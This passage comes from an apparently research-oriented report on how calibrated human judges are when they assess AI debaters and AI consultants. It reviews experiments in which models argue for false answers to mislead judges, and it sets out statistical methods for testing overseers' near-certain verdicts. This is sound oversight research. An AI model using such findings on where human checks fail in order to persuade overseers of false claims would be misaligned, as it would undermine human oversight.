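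The 95% cap on the scale also prevents this experiment from showing whether judges are reliable when they are nearly certain. If a judge is right 96% of the time when they feel 99% sure, they would be overconfident if they could enter 99%, but the cap makes them enter 95%, so they look slightly underconfident. The cap may be a sensible precaution because it stops anyone from entering 99%, but results collected under it don't show how the same judges would behave without it.

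Khan and colleagues also changed several other things that could have made their judges more cautious. Every debate ran for three rounds, partly because the New York judges had often stopped too early. The researchers used only questions that all the careful readers had called answerable and unambiguous, which should have left fewer errors in the answer key. They dropped nine of their original thirty judges, keeping those who agreed best with the others and explained their verdicts best. The remaining judges spent one to two hours on an online calibration game before the main experiment. Nobody tested these changes separately, so we can't tell which mattered.

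The game replaced a quadratic score, which works like the Brier score and rewards honest probabilities. Khan and colleagues showed judges this score during training, but many judges concluded that they could maximise it by giving the highest possible confidence every time. The score couldn't encourage caution in people who misread it this way, and the researchers removed it before the main experiment.

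Their judges' mistakes otherwise resembled those in New York. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike readers of an unfamiliar story, people judging public controversies already have opinions, and may already be too confident in them. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. These judges assessed factual claims, such as the claim that cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In each session, a judge gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, went through three rounds with OpenAI's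 GPT-4o acting as either two debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after | Brier score for stating the final accuracy every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 | 0.240 |

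Before reading anything, both groups had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 that comes from saying 50% every time, even though they were right more often than not. After the debates, the debate judges' score was slightly better than 0.25. Consultancy left its judges' accuracy almost unchanged but made their score much worse, so nearly all of the decline came from their confidence. The last column, calculated from the final accuracy, gives the score each group could have had by picking the same answers with one suitable level of confidence. Debate judges ended 0.021 worse than that score and consultancy judges 0.095 worse.

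Debate improved calibration here, but judges remained overconfident in both set-ups, most of all when they were more than 80% confident. People with mainstream views who started wrong and stayed wrong became about 20 points more confident after a consultancy and about 10 points more after a debate, even though one debater had argued for the right answer.

Rahman and colleagues also split the results by how confident the judges had been at the start.

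| Confidence at the start | Right answers abandoned after debate | Right answers abandoned after consultancy | Wrong answers corrected after debate | Wrong answers corrected after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 11.8% | 40.7% | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 20.2% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 13.1% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 41.9% |

Debate helped judges keep right answers at every level of confidence. It had no statistically significant advantage over consultancy in correcting wrong ones at any level (last two columns). After a debate, judges still held two thirds of the wrong answers they had been strongly confident in.

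Together with the final accuracy at each level, these percentages imply that debate judges with low confidence went from about 57% right to 77%, those with moderate confidence from about 56% to 67%, and those with strong confidence from about 70% to 71%. Nearly all the benefit went to people who already knew they were unsure. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes debate will fix overconfidence, because the most confident judges were the ones who most needed correcting.

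The experiment's comparison of debate with consultancy is seriously flawed because everyone did the consultancies first. The researchers then invited 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Practice and selection could account for some of debate's advantage. Starting Brier scores were almost equal in the two conditions, so the chosen judges were not better calibrated before they read the arguments, but they may well have been better at reading them. The before-and-after changes within the debates don't depend on this comparison, and neither does the finding that strongly confident judges barely improved.

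### An adviser that is usually right

In the consultancies so far, the adviser defended the wrong answer about half the time. People who use a real AI system expect it to be right more often than that. *Confirmation bias*, published in its final form in 2026, reports two experiments in which the participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

The first experiment had 192 participants and used questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of the participants talked with the model straight away, and the other half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, a loss of three points on the questions it got right would cancel a gain of nine points on the others. An opposing argument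 makes people doubt correct answers as well as wrong ones, and a mostly reliable adviser gives more correct answers to doubt.

In the second experiment, people read a long answer from the model and then researched it online themselves. Some also had guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Someone who already expects an answer to be right may search mainly for agreement, which would make the search a less independent check than it feels. An overseer who feels sure after looking something up may therefore be more confident than the evidence they found justifies.

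*Confirmation bias* also reanalyzes data from an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. People could have achieved much of the original success by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy involves no real checking, and it helps less as models improve because it depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't. The paper draws a modest conclusion because its null results apply only to the simple procedures it tested.

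A judge's confidence should also depend on how often the adviser is right. In the New York experiment, judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers that human consultants defended. If right and wrong answers were equally common, the judges must have accepted about 88% of the right ones, given their overall accuracy, and an accepted answer was right about 69% of the time. If the same judges kept these acceptance rates with an adviser who was right 90% of the time, they would accept 792 right answers and 40 wrong ones out of 1,000, so an accepted answer would be right 95% of the time. They would reject 60 wrong answers and 108 right ones, so most of their rejections would be mistakes. A level of confidence that is too high for one adviser could therefore be about right for the other, even though the judges' skill is the same.

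### When the adviser states its own confidence

An AI system can also tell the judge how sure it is. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People first answered alone. They then saw advice that they believed came from an AI system, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles.

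The confidence label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it was high for right advice or low for wrong advice. It was misleading on seven, where this pattern was reversed, and medium on the other five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with helpful labels but by only 2 with misleading ones. People were much more willing to give up a right answer for wrong advice when that advice was labeled high-confidence. On the researchers' index of this tendency, people scored 0.46 with misleading labels and 0.14 with helpful ones. The opposite mistake, rejecting right advice because its confidence label was low, was even more common.

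The researchers call the helpful labels "calibrated", but besides matching an average success rate, the labels perfectly separated right advice from wrong advice (discrimination). No real system's labels are that good, so a gain of 20 points is probably the most honest confidence labels could achieve on these puzzles. The misleading labels were equally extreme in the other direction.

People saw both kinds of label mixed together, and overall a label of high or low confidence was helpful only slightly more often than it was misleading. The participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that the labels were worth ignoring, and they kept responding to how sure the system sounded. Fregosi and colleagues point out that everyone saw the puzzles in the same order and that different puzzles carried different labels, so differences in difficulty may have affected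 the results. The participants also rated their own confidence on a four-step scale, which is too coarse to show how often they were wrong when nearly certain.

The experiment had no opposing advocate. When two equally confident advocates disagree in a debate, the judge has an obvious reason not to treat confidence as evidence. A judge who hears from a single adviser sees no such disagreement. This may be part of why consultancy raises confidence so much, though none of these experiments tested it directly.

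### What an opposing argument can and can't correct

The clearest benefit of an opponent is that someone besides the judge has a reason to raise contrary evidence. In both experiments with hidden stories, the judge's failure to extract that evidence was the most common cause of wrong verdicts in consultancy. A judge who reads only one side can't tell whether the story contains no contrary evidence or the consultant is hiding it. In Griffin and Tversky's terms, an opponent helps the judge see the weight of a striking passage as well as its strength. This fits the finding that people with right answers were much less likely to abandon them after a debate, because someone had argued against the wrong answer.

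An opponent does less to correct a judge who has already made up their mind, whether before the debate or after its first round. A subtler problem is how much the judge should conclude when the opponent has no good reply. If opponents always exposed false claims, the lack of a good reply would prove the claim true, but real opponents sometimes miss the decisive passage, so it is not proof.

The New York data give a rough idea of how far this limits confidence. Of the 24 mistakes in human debates, about 11 involved a debater who had the right answer but failed to use important evidence. That is 7% of all 154 debates, and the true rate of such failures must be higher, because this count leaves out debates where the judge got the answer right anyway. If an opponent fails to refute a false claim 7% of the time, and nobody can refute a true one, a true claim is about 14 times as likely to survive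 as a false one. A judge who starts from even odds can then be about 93% confident in a claim that survives. To reach 99%, the judge would need an opponent who misses the refutation only about 1% of the time, or further evidence that doesn't depend on the opponent.

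## Measuring a judge's error rate above 90%

Experiments so far give only rough error rates for near-certain verdicts, and those rates come from particular people judging particular questions. An organisation that relies on its own judges has to measure their error rates itself. It needs arguments about claims already known to be true or false, including many convincing arguments for false claims. The judges then state probabilities on a scale that distinguishes between values above 90%, and the testers count errors above cut-offs they fixed in advance.

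### Arguments with known answers

Testing a judge requires questions whose answers the tester knows and the judge cannot look up. The New York team hid the story from its judges. Carro and colleagues instead chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. In one pair, the statements were that US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market and that it concerned only exploratory research. The same model argued for both statements, so judges could not use differences in style between models to identify the true one. For an organisation's own judges, the best material is probably past work of the same kind that somebody later checked with more effort, such as code that a tester has since run.

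Questions chosen because people get them wrong produce confident errors quickly, but the error rate on them will be higher than in ordinary work. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, wrote 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and tested them on 90 students. The students were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, with an average confidence of 64.3%. A tester who wants both a supply of confident errors and the error rate in ordinary work should keep a random sample of ordinary cases apart from the hard ones and report the two separately.

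Weak arguments for false claims cause the opposite problem, because they are easy to reject and so make judges look more reliable than they are. *Confirmation bias* notes that a model told to defend a wrong answer may do it badly, especially after training to be truthful. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for what they already believe. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to keep to an assigned position, since two models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up agreeing. One remedy is to include wrong answers that the model gave without being told to. Another is to generate several arguments for each false claim and keep the one that convinces the most people in a pilot group that takes no part in the test.

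Judges shouldn't learn the answers until the test is over. When Jones and colleagues told people the right answer after each conversation, people came to trust an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Feedback during the test therefore changes how people judge, so the test won't show how they judge without it.

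### A scale with room at the top

*Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) found that answers on visual scales were slightly more valid than answers people wrote in. But on a slider 500 pixels wide, the range from 99% to 100% takes up only five pixels. A short list of levels works better near certainty: 50%, 75%, 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.9%, each with its meaning beside it (for 99.9%, "wrong once in 1,000"). It's best to leave out 100%, because no record could be long enough to justify it. The levels offered may influence judges, so they should use the same list in the test and in their real work.

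A judge who gives a claim a 1% chance of being true is 99% confident that it is false, so testers should include that verdict when measuring the error rate above 90%. They should count endorsements of false claims separately from rejections of true ones, because endorsing a false claim usually does more harm.

For each cut-off, they then record how many verdicts lie at or above it and how many of those are wrong. Carro and colleagues did something similar. Their judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, 74.0% when they rated their confidence at 75 or more, and 75.0% when they rated it at 85 or more, which they did for 27.6% of verdicts. Raising the cut-off from 75 to 85 therefore improved accuracy by only one percentage point. The ratings weren't probabilities, so the 75.0% figure doesn't prove that the judges were overconfident.

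### What an average calibration error hides

A calibration curve plots the share of right answers against stated probability, and a perfectly calibrated judge's curve follows the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the banded average from the New York experiment. If band $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ verdicts, with average confidence $\text{conf}_b$ and accuracy $\text{acc}_b$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

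Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts and is perfectly calibrated on 950 of them. The other 50 are all at 99%, and 10 of those are wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05 × 0.19, or about 0.01, which looks excellent. But the judge's error rate on those 50 verdicts is 20%, which is 20 times the stated 1%, and nobody will check them again.

Wide bands can hide even more error. If 500 verdicts at 91% confidence are right 97% of the time, and 500 at 99% are right 93% of the time, then average confidence and accuracy in a single band from 90% to 100% are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. The ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error, which *V-ECE* (2026) gives a way to recover.

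*Socrates Loss* (2026) rejects reporting the worst band instead of the average because sparsely filled bands make that measure unstable. If a band holds only five verdicts, all at 99%, a single error produces a gap of 19 points. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) instead weights each error by 1/(1 − confidence), so an error at 99% counts ten times as much as one at 90%. The score is the sum of these weights divided by the number of verdicts. A calibrated judge scores about 1, while a judge with 4 errors in 100 verdicts at 99% scores 4, because it made four times as many errors as its confidence implies. The paper also proves that this score can be arbitrarily large even when the ECE is tiny.

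### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, object to ECE for a different reason. Strictly defined, it compares confidence with accuracy at every separate value a forecaster uses. If each value occurs only once or twice, no amount of ingenuity will reveal the accuracy at 97.3%, and sorting values into bands changes the quantity being measured. They prove that nobody can guarantee a low ECE from data alone unless the forecaster uses a limited number of distinct values. (A fixed list of levels meets this condition.)

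Their alternative, cutoff calibration error, considers every possible range of stated probabilities and reports the worst. Let $p_i$ be the judge's confidence in verdict $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The estimate from $n$ verdicts is

$$\max_{\text{ranges } I}\;\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,p_i \in I}(y_i - p_i)\right|.$$

In the example with verdicts at 91% and 99%, take a range that contains only the 99% verdicts. The judge got 465 of these right, but the stated confidence implied 495. That shortfall of 30 in 1,000 verdicts gives an error of 0.03, whereas the ECE was zero.

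This measure suits decisions that depend on a threshold, such as approving a system when the judge's probability is above 95%. Rossellini and colleagues show that a small cutoff error limits the harm from taking the judge's probabilities at face value. If each mistake carries a loss of at most 1, the average loss is at most twice the cutoff error above the lowest achievable by adjusting the probabilities while keeping them in the same order.

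The cutoff error can still hide a large gap in a small top group. For the judge with 10 errors in 50 verdicts at 99%, it is about 0.01, just like the ECE, because both measures divide by all 1,000 verdicts. Dividing the cutoff error by the share of verdicts in a range shows how large the gap there could be. Here, 0.0095/0.05 gives the true 19 points. The guarantee on the estimate is also very loose. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 22/√n of the truth, where n is the number of verdicts, so an accuracy of 0.01 would take around five million verdicts. Real estimates will usually be much closer, since the guarantee covers every range and every possible forecaster.

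Cutoff calibration error is therefore useful for searching the whole probability scale for miscalibration. But a tester checking near-certain verdicts already knows which range matters, and can count the errors in it.

### How many verdicts it takes

A clean record proves less than it seems to. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that if a complication hasn't happened in n operations, its risk could still be as high as 3/n. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, explains why. If a judge's error rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ right verdicts in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that leaves this chance at 5% or more is the 95% upper bound, and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

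$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The two best judges in New York judged 36 human debates between them and were right every time. Their error rate could still be as high as about 8%. Even that figure is optimistic, because Michael and colleagues chose these judges after seeing their records, and the judges may have been well below 99% confident in some of their verdicts.

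The next table shows how many verdicts a tester needs for the upper bound to fall to the stated error rate.

| Accuracy to support | With no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

Only verdicts at or above the confidence cut-off count toward the measured error rate. If judges reach 99% confidence in a quarter of their sessions, collecting 300 such verdicts takes 1,200 sessions. Supporting a figure of 99.9% would take more sessions than almost any budget allows.

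The test is also harsh. A judge who is right exactly 99% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 verdicts without an error, so failing it isn't evidence of overconfidence. For that, the tester should ask how often a judge who deserved the 99% would do this badly. Such a judge would make four or more errors in 100 verdicts about 2% of the time, so four errors are good evidence that the judge is overconfident. (The significance test that Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose would put the chance nearer 0.1%. It relies on a normal approximation, which their own simulations show to be too optimistic in samples of 100.)

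Suppose a judge claims to be wrong 1% of the time. If the true error rate is 5%, a test of 100 verdicts will detect the overconfidence in about three tests out of four. If the true rate is 2%, twice the stated rate, only one test in seven will detect it. A single error in 100 verdicts is consistent with an error rate of 1% but also with one of 4.7%, so the tester can't yet tell whether the judge is overconfident.

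Ordinary error bars are misleading when errors are this rare. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero when every answer is right. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software provides, or a simple Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong data. For 4 errors in 100, the textbook interval runs from 0.2% to 7.8%, which includes the 1% error rate the judge claimed, while the Wilson interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, which excludes it.

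All these figures assume independent verdicts. If ten judges each read the same 30 arguments, the tester has 300 verdicts but perhaps little more information than 30 would give, because an argument that fools one judge may fool the others. In the worst case, a record with no errors shows only that the error rate is below about 10%, rather than below about 1%. Testing more arguments is usually more informative than adding judges per argument.

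### Mistakes in the answer key

Even a perfect judge will seem to make mistakes if the key is wrong, as the estimated ceiling of 92.5% in the New York debates illustrated. For a two-way question, suppose the judge is right with probability $a$ and the key is wrong with probability $e$, independently. The judge matches the key when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

A judge who is right 99% of the time appears to be right 94.1% of the time when scored against an answer key in which 5% of the answers are wrong. The tester counts 59 errors per thousand verdicts, though the judge made only 10, and about 50 of the 59 come from errors in the key.

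A 5% error rate in the answer key is realistic. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found faults in 5% of GSM8K, a widely used set of school math problems, and in up to 30% of the questions checked in reading-comprehension sets. As answers improve, the key causes a larger share of the apparent errors. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 152 questions from three physics benchmarks on which a leading model seemed to fail at every attempt. In 148 cases, the question, the key or the grading was at fault. Choosing questions for their difficulty makes this worse. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a set of images selected because models misclassify them, and found that 42% to 48% of the best models' errors were on images with suspect labels.

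Rechecking only the verdicts marked as errors biases the measured error rate downward, because corrections can only help the judge. If a judge shares a popular misconception with whoever wrote the answer key, the verdict will be marked right and nobody will recheck it. So reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the confident verdicts that matched the key, without knowing which verdicts matched and which were marked as errors.

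Models can help people choose which labels to check. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question on which at least one of several models disagreed with the answer key. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the pattern of 114 models' answers to flag doubtful items, and 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. People should still decide whether a label is correct, particularly if a related model wrote the arguments in the test. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a workable process in which models flag items and human reviewers then settle each label independently under a fixed two-out-of-three rule.

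Testing verdicts given with 99% confidence requires an answer key with an error rate well below 1%. If the key is wrong 1% of the time, even a perfect judge has only a 5% chance of matching it on all of 300 verdicts.

### One judge or all of them

Few judges will give 300 verdicts at 99%, so testers tend to pool verdicts from several judges. Pooling can make two badly calibrated judges look well calibrated. If one is right 99% of the time when saying 95%, the other is right 91% of the time, and both give the same number of verdicts, their combined record is 95%. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes the same cancellation across different kinds of input to a model, and it could also happen across the topics a single judge covers. The top of a pooled curve also over-represents the judges who say 99% most often.

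Whether to measure the pooled error rate or each judge's rate depends on how the organisation uses the verdicts. If it assigns cases to judges at random and cares about the total number of mistakes, the pooled rate is the one to use, provided each judge gets the same share of cases in the test as in real work. If one person's verdict can approve a system, that person's record matters. A practical compromise is to test the group at 99% and each judge at 90%, since 29 verdicts without an error are enough for the 90% test.

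### The share of false claims

The error rate among confident verdicts depends on how many of the claims are false, as it did for answers accepted from an adviser. Suppose a judge assigns a 99% probability of being true to 60% of true claims and 2% of false ones.

| Share of claims that are false | True claims given 99%, per 1,000 | False claims given 99%, per 1,000 | Error rate among verdicts of 99% |
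|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 540 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 300 | 10 | 3.2% |
| 80% | 120 | 16 | 11.8% |

The same judge errs less often than their stated confidence implies in the first row, but almost 12 times as often as it implies in the last. A single error rate is therefore meaningless unless we know the mix of claims it was measured on.

It isn't always practical to test a judge on the real mix of true and false claims. If only 5% of claims are false, a test of 1,000 includes just 50 false ones, and even if the judge endorses none of them, its rate of endorsing false claims could still be 6%. It's more efficient to make about half the test claims false, measure how often the judge gives 99% to true and to false claims, and then calculate the error rate for the real mix.

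This calculation assumes that judges behave the same way under both mixes. Judges who know that the system is nearly always right may read its arguments less critically. Without feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments didn't come to trust a reliable assistant more, which is mildly reassuring, but they had only five conversations each. A smaller second test with the real mix would show whether the assumption holds.

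### Signs of a bad measurement

- The results include an overall calibration error but not the number of verdicts and errors at 95% and 99%.
- The testers chose the cut-off after seeing the data. Trying four cut-offs and reporting the worst gives chance up to four opportunities to produce an alarming result.
- The count includes probabilities from every turn of a session, so one mistaken belief can appear as several errors.
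- The testers dropped the weaker judges but apply the results to everyone.
- Judges almost never fall for a false claim, and nobody has checked whether the arguments for those claims would persuade anyone.
- A few arguments account for most of the confident errors. The key may be wrong about them, or they may contain a trick that works on nearly everybody, and only reading them will tell which.
- Judges have seen the same items before, or could have found the answers online.

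## What feedback and training change

Once an organisation knows how often its judges are wrong at high confidence, it can tell them. Judges can learn which answer was right after each case (outcome feedback) or how often they were right at each level of stated confidence (performance feedback). They can also learn more about the task, such as what a misleading argument looks like, or take a course on thinking in probabilities. These remedies address different weaknesses, though many trials combined several of them.

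Training can make a judge better calibrated by lowering the judge's confidence in every verdict or by teaching the judge which verdicts are less reliable. Suppose a judge gives 99% to 1,000 claims, of which 850 are true. After training, the judge might give 85% to all 1,000. The judge would then be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could say which 150 claims are false. Alternatively, the judge might learn to keep 99% for 600 claims, of which 594 are true, and give 64% to the other 400, of which 256 are true. The judge would be just as well calibrated, but could also tell which verdicts are more reliable, and 600 of them would be safe to act on.

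Getting judges to give less extreme probabilities is useful, because somebody will probably double-check a claim rated 85% likely and not one rated 99%. But it does harm if judges stay just as cautious on easier claims that deserve high probabilities.

### Telling judges which answers were right

Outcome feedback alone often does little for calibration. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments in which 610 and 871 people chose the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. One group learned after each answer whether it was right, and after each block of questions what percentage they had got right. Another group also received a score for each stated probability and, after each block, a summary of how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither group's calibration improved.

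Overconfidence near certainty is hard to correct partly because errors are rare. If judges said 99% but were right 95% of the time, more than a third of them would see no errors in 20 such verdicts and conclude that their 99% was justified. Most of the others would see a single error, which is easy to attribute to bad luck.

Earlier trials had mixed results. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) attribute this to differences in how accurately the feedback showed people how well they were doing. In one trial, Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard, and told half the participants the answers. On the next 30 questions, those participants were slightly underconfident, while the others were overconfident. The practice questions contained no information about which later answers would be doubtful, so learning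 the answers lowered people's confidence across the board. In another trial, Stankov and Crawford found that outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they felt they were doing better than they were.

Outcome feedback is more useful for teaching people how far to trust an adviser than how far to trust their own verdicts. Jones and colleagues' participants learned to distrust an assistant that was always wrong, but only if they found out the right answers. The New York debate judges learned the right answer after every session but were still overconfident above 90%.

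### Showing judges their own record

Performance feedback can correct a judge who consistently assigns too high a probability to a given feeling of certainty. In the best-known trial, in 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had 12 participants answer 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 training sessions. After each session, participants saw a graph of their calibration and discussed it with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Koriat and colleagues report that the participants' average overconfidence fell from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0.

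Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. Koriat and colleagues suggest that people had learned a simple adjustment to the numbers they reported. Discrimination didn't improve, which fits that explanation. The benefit also didn't carry over to questions with different content, even though people answered them on the same probability scale.

It isn't clear why this feedback worked when Martin and Mandel's did not. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants saw their record at each level of confidence and discussed it with someone, whereas Martin and Mandel's saw a score and an overall figure. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had only 12 participants, compared with Martin and Mandel's nearly 1,500. Some lighter training has also worked. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2024), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had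 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training took less than 30 minutes and modestly reduced overconfidence. The study was exploratory and relied on comparing similar students, so unmeasured differences between them could explain some of the effect.

Stone and Opel show most clearly what performance feedback does at the ends of the probability scale. They asked 84 students who knew little about art history to look at slides of artworks and give the probability that each came from the later of two periods. Everyone first heard a short talk on calibration and judged 100 slides, half hard and half easy. One group then saw their own calibration graphs and received a few minutes of individual advice. A second group attended a 30-minute art history lecture and practised on 20 slides, and a third did an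 unrelated task. All three groups then judged another 100 slides.

| Training | Slides | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Overconfidence before (points) | Overconfidence after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own record | Hard | 56% | 58% | 18.8 | 10.6 |
| Own record | Easy | 73% | 75% | 4.2 | −2.2 |
| Art lecture | Hard | 57% | 71% | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Art lecture | Easy | 74% | 81% | 4.1 | 11.2 |
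| Neither | Hard | 58% | 60% | 18.8 | 16.8 |
| Neither | Easy | 75% | 79% | 4.9 | 2.3 |

Students who saw their own record became less overconfident on the hard slides and slightly underconfident on the easy ones. Compared with the untrained group, the improvement on the hard slides was barely statistically significant, and the change on the easy slides was not significant. The students did not get better at telling the periods apart.

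The experimenter had advised the students who saw their record to avoid extreme numbers where appropriate. In the other two groups, 0% and 100% were the most common answers and generally the worst calibrated. The students given this feedback rarely gave either answer, and most of their answers lay between 30% and 70%. But when they did give extreme answers, they were right only about as often as students in the other groups.

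This matters to an organisation that acts only on near-certain verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 99% to 400 claims and is wrong about 60 of them. If feedback cuts the number of such verdicts to 100 but 15% of them are still wrong, the judge makes 15 confident errors instead of 60. That is a large reduction in harm, yet anyone relying on one of the remaining verdicts runs the same risk as before. A training report should therefore give both the number of errors at 99% and the error rate. (The students answered in steps of ten percentage points, so the experiment can't show whether feedback helps people distinguish 95% from 99%.)

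### Teaching judges about the task

The art lecture had the opposite effect. It made students much better at recognising periods and improved their discrimination, but their confidence rose at least as much as their accuracy. On the easy slides, accuracy rose by 7 points and average confidence by about 14, so the students became more overconfident.

Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture sounded too definite. It presented the characteristics of each period as conclusive, so students may have expected to get nearly everything right. In an earlier experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people study samples of European and American handwriting and work out the differences for themselves. These people were right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for people without the training, and were better calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attribute the better calibration to the task becoming easier.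 Stone and Opel add that people who had to find their own rules probably didn't expect to improve so much.

More information can raise confidence without improving accuracy much. In a 1965 study, Stuart Oskamp gave clinical psychologists and students more and more details of one man's life and asked them difficult questions about him. Their confidence kept rising while their accuracy hardly changed.

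A course on how AI systems mislead people would be similar to the art lecture. It might help judges notice a quotation taken out of context, but judges who find no such trick could become too sure that there isn't one. The course should therefore include misleading arguments that show none of the signs it teaches. Judges should also see a new record of their calibration afterwards, because they would have known less and been less confident when any earlier record was made.

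### An hour of instruction in a forecasting tournament

The most encouraging evidence comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to about 45 minutes of online training in probability and others to none, and had some work alone and others in teams.

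The training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, and to average the available estimates from models, polls and experts. It also warned them about overconfidence and tested them, with feedback on their answers. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores in both years. Both their calibration and their discrimination improved, though the statistical evidence was much stronger for discrimination. Simply lowering all high probabilities can't explain the improvement in discrimination. The researchers didn't test the parts of the training separately, so the advice on how to research a question may have helped more than the warnings did.

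Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts from three years of the tournament. Their confidence figure is the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely. It averaged 65.4%, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time, so overconfidence was 2.1 points. (The paper's abstract gives 3%.)

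| Condition | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Among people working alone, training lowered confidence by 1.4 points and raised accuracy by 0.8, so about two thirds of the improvement came from lower confidence and one third from higher accuracy. The training took only an hour, yet its benefit did not fade during the forecasting year, which lasted about nine months. Regular scores may have helped to maintain it.

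Overconfidence was much worse at the extremes than these averages suggest. Forecasters said 100% in 7.8% of their forecasts, and those forecasts came true only 84% of the time. If every forecast counts equally, the 100% forecasts account for about 1.2 of the 2.1 points of average overconfidence. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, so outcomes given 100% were less likely to happen than those given 95%. Accuracy dropped as confidence approached 100% in all four conditions, including the trained teams, whose average overconfidence was under one point.

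Timing explains part of the problem. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made in the last fifth. They attribute this to people becoming certain early and not returning to update their forecasts. The New York judges who ended a debate after one round made a similar mistake. Requiring a second look before a near-certain verdict becomes final might help both groups more than another lesson on overconfidence.

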